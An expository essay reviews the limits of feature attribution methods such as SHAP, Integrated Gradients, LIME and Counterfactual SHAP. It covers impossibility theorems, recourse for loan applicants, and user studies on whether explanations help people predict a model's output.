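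The other assumption is that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments like the three above. This easily holds for neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. One hidden layer of three such units can produce any of the models in the table, so the models that mislead a reader need not be stranger than the others. The rising and falling models are mirror images, and Bilodeau and colleagues point out more generally that for every model on which a rule gives the right answer, there is an equally simple one on which it gives the wrong answer.

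### Why the best guarantee equals a coin toss

Bilodeau and colleagues describe the reader's task as a hypothesis test so that they can cover every possible way of reading the scores. The null hypothesis might be that the model's output is constant in feature $j$ near the input, and the alternative that it varies by a significant amount. A test is any rule that takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. It could be a simple cutoff, a complicated program, or the judgment of a person or language model given only the scores.

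Two numbers describe how good a test is. Specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when the hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. A perfect test would have 1 for both. The theorem concerns the values that a test can guarantee for every model in the class, and its bound is

$$\text{Specificity} \le 1 - \text{Sensitivity}.$$

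The three models illustrate why the bound holds. Suppose a test rejects the null hypothesis with probability $p$ when it receives a score of 0.5. The flat model and the rising model both get that score, so the test rejects with probability $p$ for both. Rejecting is wrong for the flat model, where the null hypothesis is true, and right for the rising model, where it is false, so the test is right with probability $1 - p$ for the flat model and $p$ for the rising one. The guaranteed specificity is therefore at most $1 - p$ and the guaranteed sensitivity at most $p$, so their sum is at most 1.

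No test based on complete and linear attributions can guarantee a better trade-off between sensitivity and specificity than ignoring the scores and tossing a biased coin. Someone who uses the coin to reject with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$, which add up to 1. Changing $p$ can therefore raise one only by lowering the other by the same amount.

The same reasoning applies to the direction of an effect. If the null hypothesis is that the output falls as the feature increases, and the alternative is that it rises, a falling model replaces the flat one.

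How often a reader is right in practice depends on which models they encounter, and the scores give no information about that. A rule such as "a positive score means that the output rises" is always right about the rising model and always wrong about the falling one, so its overall accuracy need not be 50%.

### When the model is random

A guarantee has to hold for the worst model in the class, and many readers will care more about the typical one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a model drawn at random. It has one feature, with

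$$f(x) = ax^2 - x,$$

where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. The input is $x = 1$, and the baseline has a mean of 0 and a second moment of 0.6, which means that $X^2$ averages 0.6.

The model outputs $a - 1$ at the input and averages $0.6a$ over the baseline. The feature's score under SHAP or Integrated Gradients is therefore

$$\phi = (a - 1) - 0.6a = 0.4a - 1,$$

which is positive when $a$ is greater than 2.5. The slope at the input is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ is greater than 0.5. For any $a$ between these two numbers, the score is negative although the output rises with the feature.

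| Value of $a$ | Probability | Sign of the score | Sign of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 69.1% | negative | negative |
| Between 0.5 and 2.5 | 30.2% | negative | positive |
| Above 2.5 | 0.6% | positive | positive |

The sign of the score correctly indicates whether the output rises or falls 69.8% of the time. This is hardly better than ignoring the score and always answering that the output falls, which would be right 69.1% of the time. Of the models whose output rises at the input, only about one in fifty have a positive score.

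The errors in this example come from reading only the sign of the score. A reader who knew the formula and the baseline could work out $a$ from the score's value, and would find that any score above −0.8 means the output is rising. But this requires knowing the family of models and having a convenient baseline. If the second moment were 1, the score would be −1 for every value of $a$, and even a reader who knew the formula could learn nothing about $a$ from it.

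### Tests on trained networks

Both results so far are about models chosen for mathematical reasons. To see whether the problem also arises in models trained on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular and three image datasets, including a set of wine-quality measurements and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and examined 20 test examples. Besides SHAP and Integrated Gradients, they tested the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input.

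The proof covers two tasks. In the first, called recourse, the test must determine from the attribution whether, near the input, the model's output increases or decreases with a feature. This is a small part of what an applicant needs to know to get a better decision, but she could hardly do without it. In the second, called spurious features, the test must determine whether the output varies with the feature at all, which matters to someone who suspects, for example, that an image classifier relies on a watermark.

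SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing: their sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1, as they do for random guesses. Some of the tests were right more than half the time, but so was guessing, because one answer was more common than the other. For example, if the output rises with a feature in 80% of cases, always answering "rises" is 80% accurate. Bilodeau and colleagues accounted for this imbalance and found that the tests were still no more accurate than guessing.

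The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME beat chance in some of the tests. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to complete methods and none of the three is complete. They also depend mainly on the model's behavior near the input, which both tasks concern.

These results show that SHAP can fail on networks that nobody designed to be misleading. They give less evidence about how common the problem is, because there were only 20 examples and the ten networks, trained on the same data, probably resemble one another. Most of the models that banks and hospitals use on tabular data may also be smoother or simpler than these networks.

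The findings are compatible with Mothilal and Tan's, who found in three datasets that SHAP's higher-ranked features were more likely to flip a decision than its lower-ranked ones. Mothilal and Tan let a feature move anywhere in its range, and a complete and linear method measures something close to the effect of that, namely the average effect of replacing the feature's value with values from across the baseline. SHAP can therefore be of some use for predicting the effects of such changes, even when it is useless for predicting the effects of changes near the input, which Bilodeau and colleagues asked about.

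### Running the model instead

Running the model once is enough to test a single specified change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that repeated runs also make it possible to answer questions about a range of changes, such as whether the model ignores a feature near the input.

The procedure draws $n$ random values of the feature from the range, runs the model on each, and rejects the null hypothesis if any output differs from the original. Its specificity is 1 because a model that is constant in the feature never produces a different output. The procedure can err only when the output does vary but every draw misses the values that change it.

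The probability of such a miss depends on how suddenly the output can change. Assume that it changes by at most $L$ for each unit of the feature, a condition known as Lipschitz continuity. If the output differs from the original by $\varepsilon$ somewhere in a neighborhood of radius $\delta$, it can't return to the original value immediately, so there is a whole stretch of feature values for which the output is different. Bilodeau and colleagues' bound is

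$$\text{Sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

The fraction is the probability that one draw lands in the stretch. The factor of 2 depends on how one measures the variation and the width of the neighborhood. If the fraction is 0.1, 44 runs give a sensitivity of 99%. For one feature, evenly spaced values work better than random ones, because if they are close enough together, no variation of size $\varepsilon$ can fall between them. An ICE curve is this test with evenly spaced values.

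Testing several features at once requires many more runs. With ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues raise the fraction to the tenth power. If the fraction is 0.4, ten runs give a sensitivity above 99% for one feature. For ten features, $0.4^{10}$ is only about 0.0001, so roughly 20,000 runs would give a sensitivity of about 88%. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example that also takes roughly 20,000 evaluations.

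For a small model on tabular data, 20,000 runs take very little time. Attributions can also require many runs. Without shortcuts, exact SHAP values for ten features require the model's average output for each of 1,024 subsets of features, which takes about 100,000 runs with a baseline of 100 inputs. The comparison is less favorable when each query to a large model costs money, or when someone has only a printed explanation and no access to the model.

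The bound also relies on knowing $L$. A decision tree has no such number because its output jumps, and for a deep network the best available figure may be far too high to be useful. Lacking a useful $L$ only limits how confidently someone can conclude that a feature has no effect. If even one run produces a different output, the feature matters, whatever $L$ is.

### Which models escape the theorem

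The proof doesn't apply to linear models, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. As in the loan example with late payments, a reader who knows that the model is linear can recover a feature's slope from its SHAP value, unless the applicant's value for that feature is average.

Monotone models offer weaker protection. Suppose a lender forces its model to respond to income in only one direction, and an applicant earns more than anyone in the baseline. A positive SHAP or Integrated Gradients score for income then means the output never falls as income rises. But the output could still be flat around her own income, with all of the increase at lower incomes, so she can't tell from the score whether a raise would help.

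Accuracy only partly limits how far a model can bend. The baseline is usually the training data, and a model that bent arbitrarily there would make bad predictions. But sometimes fitting the data requires a bend, as when a risk is lowest in the middle of a range, and accuracy sets no limit for combinations of features that never occur in the data. Suppose half of all past applicants had both faults and half had neither. The model of the bank that denies applicants with both faults and that of the bank that denies applicants with either would then be equally accurate, and SHAP would give each fault a score of 0.25 under both. The models would differ only in their response to someone who had removed one fault, which is the case the applicant is asking about.

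*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result of this kind. When two features are always equal in the data, changing the model's outputs for inputs where they differ can alter the scores from the most widely used version of SHAP without changing any of the model's predictions on real cases.

They mainly aim to establish what a reader must already know about a model for an explanation to add anything. They start with all the functions that the reader considers possible and that give the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining set has lower Rademacher complexity than the original set, meaning that its members are less able to match randomly assigned labels.

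By this standard, SHAP is not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The scores depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the input being explained. A deep enough tree can put tiny boxes around any number of other inputs and give each box any output without affecting the scores. If the reader knows an upper limit on the tree's depth, SHAP becomes informative, because the boxes can't all be tiny. The scores and the prediction together determine the model's average output, and when depth is limited, that average restricts what the tree can output elsewhere.

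Günther and colleagues show that SHAP remains uninformative even for additive models when each feature's own function can be a tree of any depth. The three models in the first table are also additive, since each has only one feature, yet they all have the same score.

However, an explanation only has to narrow down the possibilities to some extent to be informative, so it may still leave a particular what-if question open. Günther and colleagues also judge explanations by what they imply for randomly drawn inputs, whereas a what-if question usually changes one or two features and keeps the rest the same. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies more directly to such questions.

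Unlike SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the gradient is unaffected by changes to the model far from the input. The model's curvature determines how small an input change must be for the gradient to give the correct direction. If the slope at the input is $s$ and can change by at most $\beta$ per unit, its sign is guaranteed to stay the same for input changes smaller than $|s|/\beta$.

The random quadratic model with $a = 1$ shows both the advantage of the gradient and its limit. At $x = 1$, the SHAP score is −0.6 even though the output rises with the feature, while the gradient is 1, which has the right sign. The slope changes by 2 per unit, so the gradient is guaranteed to give the right direction for changes of up to 0.5. Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the output from 0 to −0.25, but lowering it further to 0 brings the output back to 0.

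A reader who doesn't know how curved the model is can't tell how far to trust the gradient. This is why Günther and colleagues find that gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if both the slope and how fast it changes have known limits. A limit on the slope alone isn't enough. Alternatively, they suggest that whoever provides the explanation could also state a region around the input where the gradient is known to change only slowly.

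Small ripples in a model can make its gradient useless for predicting the effect of anything but the tiniest change. The function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but its slope varies between −9 and 11. SHAP is more helpful here because the ripples can change its score by at most 0.02. A reader who knew that the model was a rippled line could divide the score by the input's distance from its average, as with a linear model, and estimate the overall slope well if that distance was not too small. Neither method is better for all models, and choosing between them requires knowledge of the model that the scores do not provide.

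The remaining way around the theorem is to choose a baseline that stays within the neighborhood, though not every such baseline works. If the baseline for the rising, falling and flat models were spread evenly from −1 to 1, all three would score 0, because the outputs on either side of the input would cancel out. A baseline spread evenly from 0 to 1 would distinguish them, with scores of −0.5 for the rising model, 0.5 for the falling one and 0 for the flat one.

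## Changing the comparison group so that attributions point to what would flip a decision

A defender of SHAP can reply that its scores are meant to explain a model's output, not to show what would change a decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) largely accept this in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. They object to using attributions to explain decisions, not to the methods themselves, and they knew of no earlier work that clearly distinguished explaining a model's output from explaining a decision.

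A decision depends on more than the model's score. A lender might accept an applicant with a fairly high probability of default, for example, if the interest rate is high enough. Even when the lender only compares the score with a threshold, a feature can have a large effect on the score and none on the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an example with three yes/no features, all present, and the score

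$$a + b + 10ac + 10bc.$$

The system decides "yes" if the score is at least 1. Here the score is 22. Using an input with none of the features as the baseline, SHAP gives $c$ 10 points and $a$ and $b$ 6 each. But $c$ can't affect the decision, because it adds to the score only when $a$ or $b$ is present, and either of those reaches the threshold on its own.

Applying SHAP to the decision, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, removes the error in this example but does not always identify the features whose removal would flip a decision. Here it gives $c$ a score of 0 and the other two features 0.5 each. A second system, with the score $a + b - 2ab - ac - bc + 3abc$, gets the same three attributions, but removing any one of its features, including $c$, flips the decision. Adding $c$ turns a yes into a no when only one of the others is present and a no into a yes when both are, so its effects cancel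 in the average.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a similar problem in real loan data. They took 71,938 three-year Lending Club loans at 13% interest, used most of them to train a model of default, and simulated a lender that refused anyone whose estimated probability of default was above 23%. For one refused applicant, changing either the loan amount or the income to the average would have been enough for approval, and SHAP gave the two features 0.5 each. When they lowered the lender's threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but SHAP still gave each feature 0.5.

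Changing the comparison group had more effect. Another refused applicant had asked for $16,122 more than the average loan and earned $9,065 less than the average income. Reducing the loan to the average would have led to approval, but raising the income to the average would not. The researchers then replaced the averages with values predicted from the applicant's other features, using regressions fitted to people the lender would accept. The loan was only $123 above its predicted value, but the income was $32,568 below, and raising the income to its predicted value would have led to approval. The loan was almost certain to be close to its predicted value, because the other features included the monthly installment, which determines the size of the loan at a fixed rate and term.

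### Comparing an applicant with similar people whom the model accepts

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version of SHAP that chooses a new comparison group for each applicant. For a rejected applicant, Counterfactual SHAP uses as its baseline the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept. It measures similarity by converting each feature to a percentile and adding up the differences. The rest of the SHAP calculation stays the same. The idea is that someone with a new account and no mortgage learns more from a comparison with accepted people in a similar position than from one with long-standing customers who own homes.

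The linear loan model from the first section shows why changing the comparison group can help. The applicant's late payments scored 0 against the average applicant but −8 against someone with one late payment. The bank approves people with her credit history and income only if they have at most one late payment, so a comparison group of approved applicants with the same history and income would put late payments at the top of the list.

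She would still need to know whether to raise or lower the feature. Counterfactual SHAP therefore adds a direction for each feature,

$$\tau_i = \text{sign}\bigl(\mathrm{E}[x'_i] - x_i\bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is the applicant's value and $\mathrm{E}[x'_i]$ is the comparison group's average. If the group has fewer late payments than she does, the advice is to have fewer.

### Measuring the cost of following the advice

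Albini and colleagues test whether such advice is useful with a measure they call counterfactual-ability. They simulate an applicant who changes only the $k$ features that contributed most to the rejection, moving each in the suggested direction. The applicant divides the change among these features either in proportion to their scores or at random, and continues until the decision flips. An explanation has higher counterfactual-ability if the total distance moved, measured in percentiles, is shorter.

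They trained tree-based models on three datasets: HELOC (applications for home-equity credit), Lending Club, and a collection of wine ratings. They compared Counterfactual SHAP with several ordinary baselines on up to 4,000 rejected cases per dataset. The hardest baseline to beat was a random sample of all the training cases that received the other decision, whether or not they resembled the applicant. The table gives the percentage of cases in which flipping the decision took less effort with Counterfactual SHAP than with this baseline, minus the percentage in which it took more, when the simulated applicant divided the effort at random.

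| Features the applicant changes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | −1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Lending Club | −7.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 17.1 |
| Wine | 7.9 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 12.0 | 9.7 |

Counterfactual SHAP did better whenever the applicant could change several features, but mostly by a small margin. Without ties, a difference of 6.4 would mean it won 53.2% of the time. When the applicant could change only the top feature, it did slightly worse on HELOC and clearly worse on Lending Club. This is a drawback because many what-if questions are about a single feature.

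The comparison also tests two changes at once. Counterfactual SHAP came with directions for each applicant, while the ordinary baselines used one direction per feature for everyone, taken from the feature's correlation with the outcome. Some of the gains may therefore come from the directions rather than the scores. The directions can also make results worse. With 1,000 neighbors instead of 100, Counterfactual SHAP fell 37 points behind on the wine data when five features could change. That dataset has only 3,428 training examples, so a group of 1,000 must include a large share of the wines in the ordinary baseline. The two sets of scores were therefore probably similar, which suggests that the directions caused the shortfall. Using a single neighbor also lost 31.7 points on HELOC with five features.

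Albini and colleagues reported all these results in relative terms because some explanations never led to a flip, however large the change to the inputs. The figures therefore don't show how often a person who followed the advice would succeed.

### When attributions and counterfactuals give the same scores

Mothilal and Tan's alternative to SHAP was to score a feature by how often it changes in a set of counterfactuals. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that a version of this frequency score is identical to a version of Counterfactual SHAP under certain conditions. SHAP must explain the yes/no decision, not the score behind it. Each counterfactual must have one unit of credit, divided equally among the features it changes. Finally, every counterfactual must be as sparse as possible,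 meaning that undoing any of its changes brings back the original decision. For $N$ such counterfactuals, both methods give feature $i$ the score

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x'} \frac{\mathbf{1}[x_i \neq x'_i]}{c(x')},$$

where $c(x')$ is the number of features that counterfactual $x'$ changes and the numerator is 1 if feature $i$ is among them.

In the proof, SHAP starts from the counterfactual, where the applicant is approved, and restores the applicant's own values one at a time. Every change was needed for approval, so the first value restored brings back the denial and gets all the credit. Each changed feature is equally likely to be restored first, so their scores are equal.

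The formula also shows that the new baseline doesn't solve the two-bank problem. At the bank that denies only applicants with both faults, each of the applicant's nearest counterfactuals removes one fault, so each fault gets full credit in half of them. At the bank that denies applicants with either fault, the only counterfactual removes both, and they share the credit. Both faults therefore score 0.5 at both banks, with the same suggested directions. The proof about guessing does not directly cover Counterfactual SHAP, because its baseline depends on the model, but the applicant still can't tell from these scores which bank would approve her if she removed one fault.

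If the counterfactuals aren't sparse, the two methods can give very different scores. Albini and colleagues describe a decision that requires $x_1$ and either $x_2$ or both $x_3$ and $x_4$, with a counterfactual that changes all four and an irrelevant fifth feature. The frequency method gives each of the five a score of 1/5. SHAP gives the first four 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and the irrelevant one 0.

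They then compared the methods on HELOC, Lending Club and the census income data. Making the counterfactuals sparse changed the SHAP-type rankings considerably (Kendall correlations of 0.43 to 0.84 between the old and new rankings). Switching from the score to the decision changed them much less (correlations of 0.89 or more). Yet the SHAP variants performed about equally well on necessity, sufficiency and counterfactual-ability. They differed most on Lending Club, in how closely the changed inputs resembled real data. Either several different rankings are about equally good at identifying what would flip a decision, or these measures are too coarse to separate them.

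### An applicant between two boundaries

Researchers often also want attributions to be continuous, meaning that a very small change in the input never makes the scores jump. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists continuity among the properties researchers have proposed. It is appealing for loans because two nearly identical applicants might expect nearly identical explanations. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove that no attribution method can guarantee both continuity and useful advice for every model.

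Their definition of useful advice is lenient. They treat the list of scores as a direction in which to move the features, and assume the person can move them only a limited distance. If some input within that distance gives a good enough result, the scores must point toward at least one such input, but the size of the scores doesn't matter. If no input within that distance would help, the scores may be anything.

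Suppose a model uses one feature, denies applicants whose value is strictly between −3 and 3, and approves everyone else. Applicants can change their value by at most 4.

| Applicant's value | Can decreasing it lead to approval? | Can increasing it lead to approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Between −3 and −1 | yes | no |
| From −1 to 1 | yes | yes |
| Between 1 and 3 | no | yes |

A useful score must be negative for the applicants in the first row and positive for those in the last. If the score is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere between −1 and 1. A score of zero indicates no direction, even though the applicant who receives it could have been approved by moving in either one.

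The conflict arises when people can move a distance from 3 up to 6, because the people who can reach the left boundary and those who can reach the right one then overlap only partly. If the distance were 2, nobody between −1 and 1 could reach either boundary, so a score of zero would be acceptable there. If it were more than 6, everyone between the boundaries could reach both, so the advice for all of them could be to increase the feature.

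Fokkema and colleagues show that this can happen with a model as simple as $x^2$, when the aim is to raise the output. They also tested common attribution methods on a toy system that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. One rejected picture would have been accepted if the background had been made either darker or lighter. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad gave every pixel a score of 0. SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, and LIME, when it treated the person and the background as two patches, gave every pixel the same large positive score. None of these scores would have helped, because making every pixel darker or lighter by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged.

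Ordinary counterfactual explanations satisfy the usefulness condition but not continuity. In the one-feature example, the nearest approved point for an applicant at −0.1 is −3, while for an applicant at 0.1 it is 3. Fokkema and colleagues would accept such jumps if necessary, since the purpose of recourse is to help people change the decision.

Counterfactual SHAP marks a feature for either an increase or a decrease, so its advice jumps between the two. The advice can also be wrong when the comparison group contains people on both sides of the applicant. Suppose the data has only 50 people at 3, and everyone else the model approves is at −3. An applicant at 1.5 would then have a comparison group split evenly between the two values. The group's average would be 0, which is below 1.5, so the advice would be to decrease the feature. But approval in that direction is 4.5 away and out of reach,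 while an increase of 1.5 would be enough.

The theorem does not rule out every model. If the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, each applicant has a single closest approved input, and the direction to it changes continuously as the applicant's input changes. Linear models have this property, but few complex ones do. Another solution is to give each applicant several directions instead of one. In the example, applicants between −1 and 1 would learn that they can move in either direction.

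### How far a feature has to move

Separate zones of approval also occur in models trained on real data. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, describe an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66%, denied her at 55%, and approved her again below about 50%. An explanation with the right feature and the right direction would still have misled her if she had cut her use to 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, the only income change that would have led to approval was a reduction of at least $581.

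These cases come from a tree-based model of credit data. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME explanations of its decisions included a feature that could flip the decision by itself, in the direction most people would expect, and at every value past some threshold.

Often no single feature can flip the decision. In a linear model for home equity lines of credit (HELOC), Cheon and colleagues found that 41.0% of rejected applicants could get approval by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two, and 22.2% could do nothing to get approval. SHAP's top four features included one that would work alone for 22.7% of all rejected applicants, or about 55% of those who had such an option. For the other 45%, the top four included no feature that would work alone. Cheon and colleagues propose ranking features by the share of permitted changes that flip the decision, which requires running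 the model on inputs with those changes.

Counterfactual SHAP gives an applicant a better choice of features when several can change, and it adds the direction to change them in, but it doesn't show how much to change them. Its attributions add up to roughly the distance between the model's output for her and the threshold, if the people in the comparison group are close to the threshold. That distance is in units of the model's output, so she can't convert it into a number of late payments without knowing how the output changes with late payments. Counterfactual-ability doesn't measure this problem, because the simulated applicant always stops where the decision flips, and a real applicant wouldn't know where that is.

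The amounts are available, however, before Counterfactual SHAP averages them. Each member of the comparison group is a complete input that the model accepts, so a bank could show the applicant a few of the closest ones along with the scores. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) starts from a single counterfactual of this kind and divides the resulting change in the model's output among the features that differ. It moves the features in small steps to capture how interactions build up, and on the German credit data this changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases compared with an equal split. The applicant would then know one set of changes that works and how much each contributed, but someone would still have to run the model on a smaller set to find out whether it would also be enough.

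## Whether attributions help people predict a model's output

Attribution scores can help someone guess how a model's output would change with its input, even when the scores don't determine the answer. People who see the scores usually also see the input and the prediction, and they already know something about the subject, such as loans or film reviews. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal measured how much LIME and four other kinds of explanation add to that knowledge. Their before-and-after design became the protocol for later tests of this kind, and researchers still use it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, applies it to language models' explanations of their own outputs.

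### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a forward simulation test in which a person sees an input and its explanation, then predicts the model's output. This is too easy with many explanation methods. A LIME explanation, for example, can include the predicted probability, so the reader only has to check whether it is above one half. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that asked people to predict outputs for the same inputs the explanations described.

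In their own forward test, they explained some inputs and asked participants about others. Each participant studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. The participant then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. The estimated effect of the explanations is the change in accuracy between the two rounds.

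The counterfactual test also had two rounds. Participants saw an input, its correct label, the model's prediction and a changed version of the input. They then predicted the model's output for the changed version. In the second round, they answered the same questions but also saw an explanation of each original prediction. The explanation couldn't directly reveal the answer because it described only the original input.

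Hase and Bansal also made it hard to do well by guessing. The model was right on half of the inputs, so someone who always gave the correct label would match the model only half the time. The model's prediction for each changed input had a 50% chance of differing from its prediction for the original. Participants had to answer every question, because if they could skip some, a method could score well by helping with only a few easy cases.

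One model judged whether excerpts from film reviews were positive or negative, and the other predicted from the Adult-Income census data whether a person earned over $50,000. To make the changed inputs, Hase and Bansal generated 10,000 random variants of each original and picked one at random from those with the prediction they needed. In the census records, they gave one to three features new random values. In the reviews, they replaced up to five words, where possible, with words used in similar ways. Some of the changed reviews don't read like anything a reviewer would write, but the model still classifies them.

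The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME gave the weights of five features, a starting value, and the total.
- Anchor gave an if-then rule under which the model nearly always makes the same prediction.
- Prototype used a separate model that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples, and showed the closest example and the features that mattered most to the match.
- Decision Boundary edited the input one step at a time until the prediction flipped, and showed the model's score at each step.
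- Composite combined the other four.

The participants were undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Each worked with one kind of explanation and one kind of data at a time, and ten later took part again with both changed. In all, they completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 responses.

### LIME's gain on census data

The table shows the change in accuracy after participants saw explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. It groups the same responses in two ways, by type of data and by type of test.

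| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
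| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Of these changes, only LIME's on tabular data and Prototype's in the counterfactual test are clearly different from zero. No method clearly helped on both tests for text. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on tabular data, but the 11-point figure combines the two tests, so it doesn't show how much LIME helped with counterfactual simulation. LIME's counterfactual figure of about 5 points combines text and tabular data and could easily be zero.

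The LIME result could also be due to chance. Its p-value is 0.014, but Hase and Bansal compared ten combinations of method and data. If no explanation had any effect, at least one of ten independent comparisons would produce a p-value this low about 13% of the time.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a later study of image classifiers, criticizes the protocol because everyone answers the questions first without explanations and then with them. People may improve through practice alone, and Hase and Bansal had no group that repeated the test without explanations. Practice seems not to have mattered in the forward test, where accuracy changed by about zero on average. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, by about 6 points on average, and some of that gain may come from seeing the same questions twice. Practice is a less convincing explanation for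 LIME's gain on tabular data, because participants who saw other explanations of the same data had the same practice and improved by only 0 to 5 points.

### Why a census record may be easier than a review

LIME's gain was 10 points larger on tabular data than on text, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 13 points, so it may be due to chance. If the difference is real, a likely reason is that the changes in the tabular test were closer to what LIME measures. In a census record, a LIME weight estimates the effect of a feature having its particular value, such as "married", instead of the other values it could take. The test replaced values with random alternatives, so a participant could subtract the weight of each changed feature from the total and see whether the result crossed one half.

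A LIME weight estimates the effect of deleting a word from a review, but the test replaced words instead. One excerpt described a film as a "cynical and serious look" at teenage boys. LIME gave it a total of 0.41, a negative prediction, with a weight of −0.18 for "cynical". The changed version replaced "cynical" with "crass" and "serious" with "deliberate". Deleting "cynical" would have raised the total to 0.59 and made the prediction positive. If "crass" is as negative as "cynical", the total stays at 0.41. The participant has to guess how the model treats "crass", because LIME has no weight for a word that wasn't in the original.

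LIME can also give too little weight to words that matter. In a positive review of a "bittersweet" film "rich with human events", the test changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", and the model's prediction became negative. All three original words were among the five that LIME listed, but each of the five had an absolute weight below 0.04. LIME's estimate with all five removed was 0.91, which is firmly positive. After participants had seen some type of explanation, only 7 of 13 responses to this question were correct.

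Census records and reviews also differ in the forward test. Every census record has the same features, so a weight for marital status in one record is at least relevant to the next, but a weight for "bittersweet" doesn't help with a review that doesn't contain the word.

The tabular result is fair evidence that attributions sometimes help people predict a model's output. It doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which doesn't cover LIME. It also provides little evidence for SHAP or Integrated Gradients, which the theorem does cover and which Hase and Bansal didn't test. Even if the 11-point gain is real, it would raise accuracy from about 71% to about 82%, so people would still get nearly one answer in five wrong.

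### Explanations that people like

Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate each explanation they saw from 1 to 7 on how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME got the highest average rating for both tabular data (5.4) and text (4.8), although it had barely changed participants' accuracy on text.

In the counterfactual test, the ratings didn't predict whether a participant would answer correctly. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy between −2.9 and +5.2 points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 points for tabular data. These ranges don't rule out a real relationship, since 5 points per step would be a large difference over the whole scale. But the study gives no reason to think that designers can find out which explanations help by asking people which ones they find helpful.

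Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using explanations whose accuracy they controlled. They showed 200 people jagged curves and told them an AI had sorted the curves into two classes. A curve's class depended on whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heatmap like those attribution methods produce marked that stretch. For some groups, they shifted the heatmap so that only part of it covered the stretch.

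| Share of the heatmap in the right place | 100% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy in predicting the class | 69% | 63% | 54% | 53% |

Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. In the last group, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect heatmaps. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were perfect, and then only weakly to moderately. Even with perfect heatmaps, many participants stayed near chance, and only 23 of 51 reached 80%. The heatmap showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered.

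### How far a weight reaches

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, had by then pointed out another difficulty with its weights in *Anchors* (2018). A LIME explanation is accurate only near the input it describes, and it doesn't show how far that region extends. For example, when a sentiment model judges a sentence containing "not bad", LIME correctly gives "not" a positive weight. Someone who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make the sentiment more positive there too. Ribeiro and colleagues call this problem unclear coverage.

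An anchor is an explanation in the form of a rule that shows which inputs it applies to, such as "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". The method searches for a rule under which the model gives the same prediction for at least 95% of random variants that satisfy it, and gives priority to rules that cover more cases. If a new sentence lacks either word, the reader knows that the rule does not apply.

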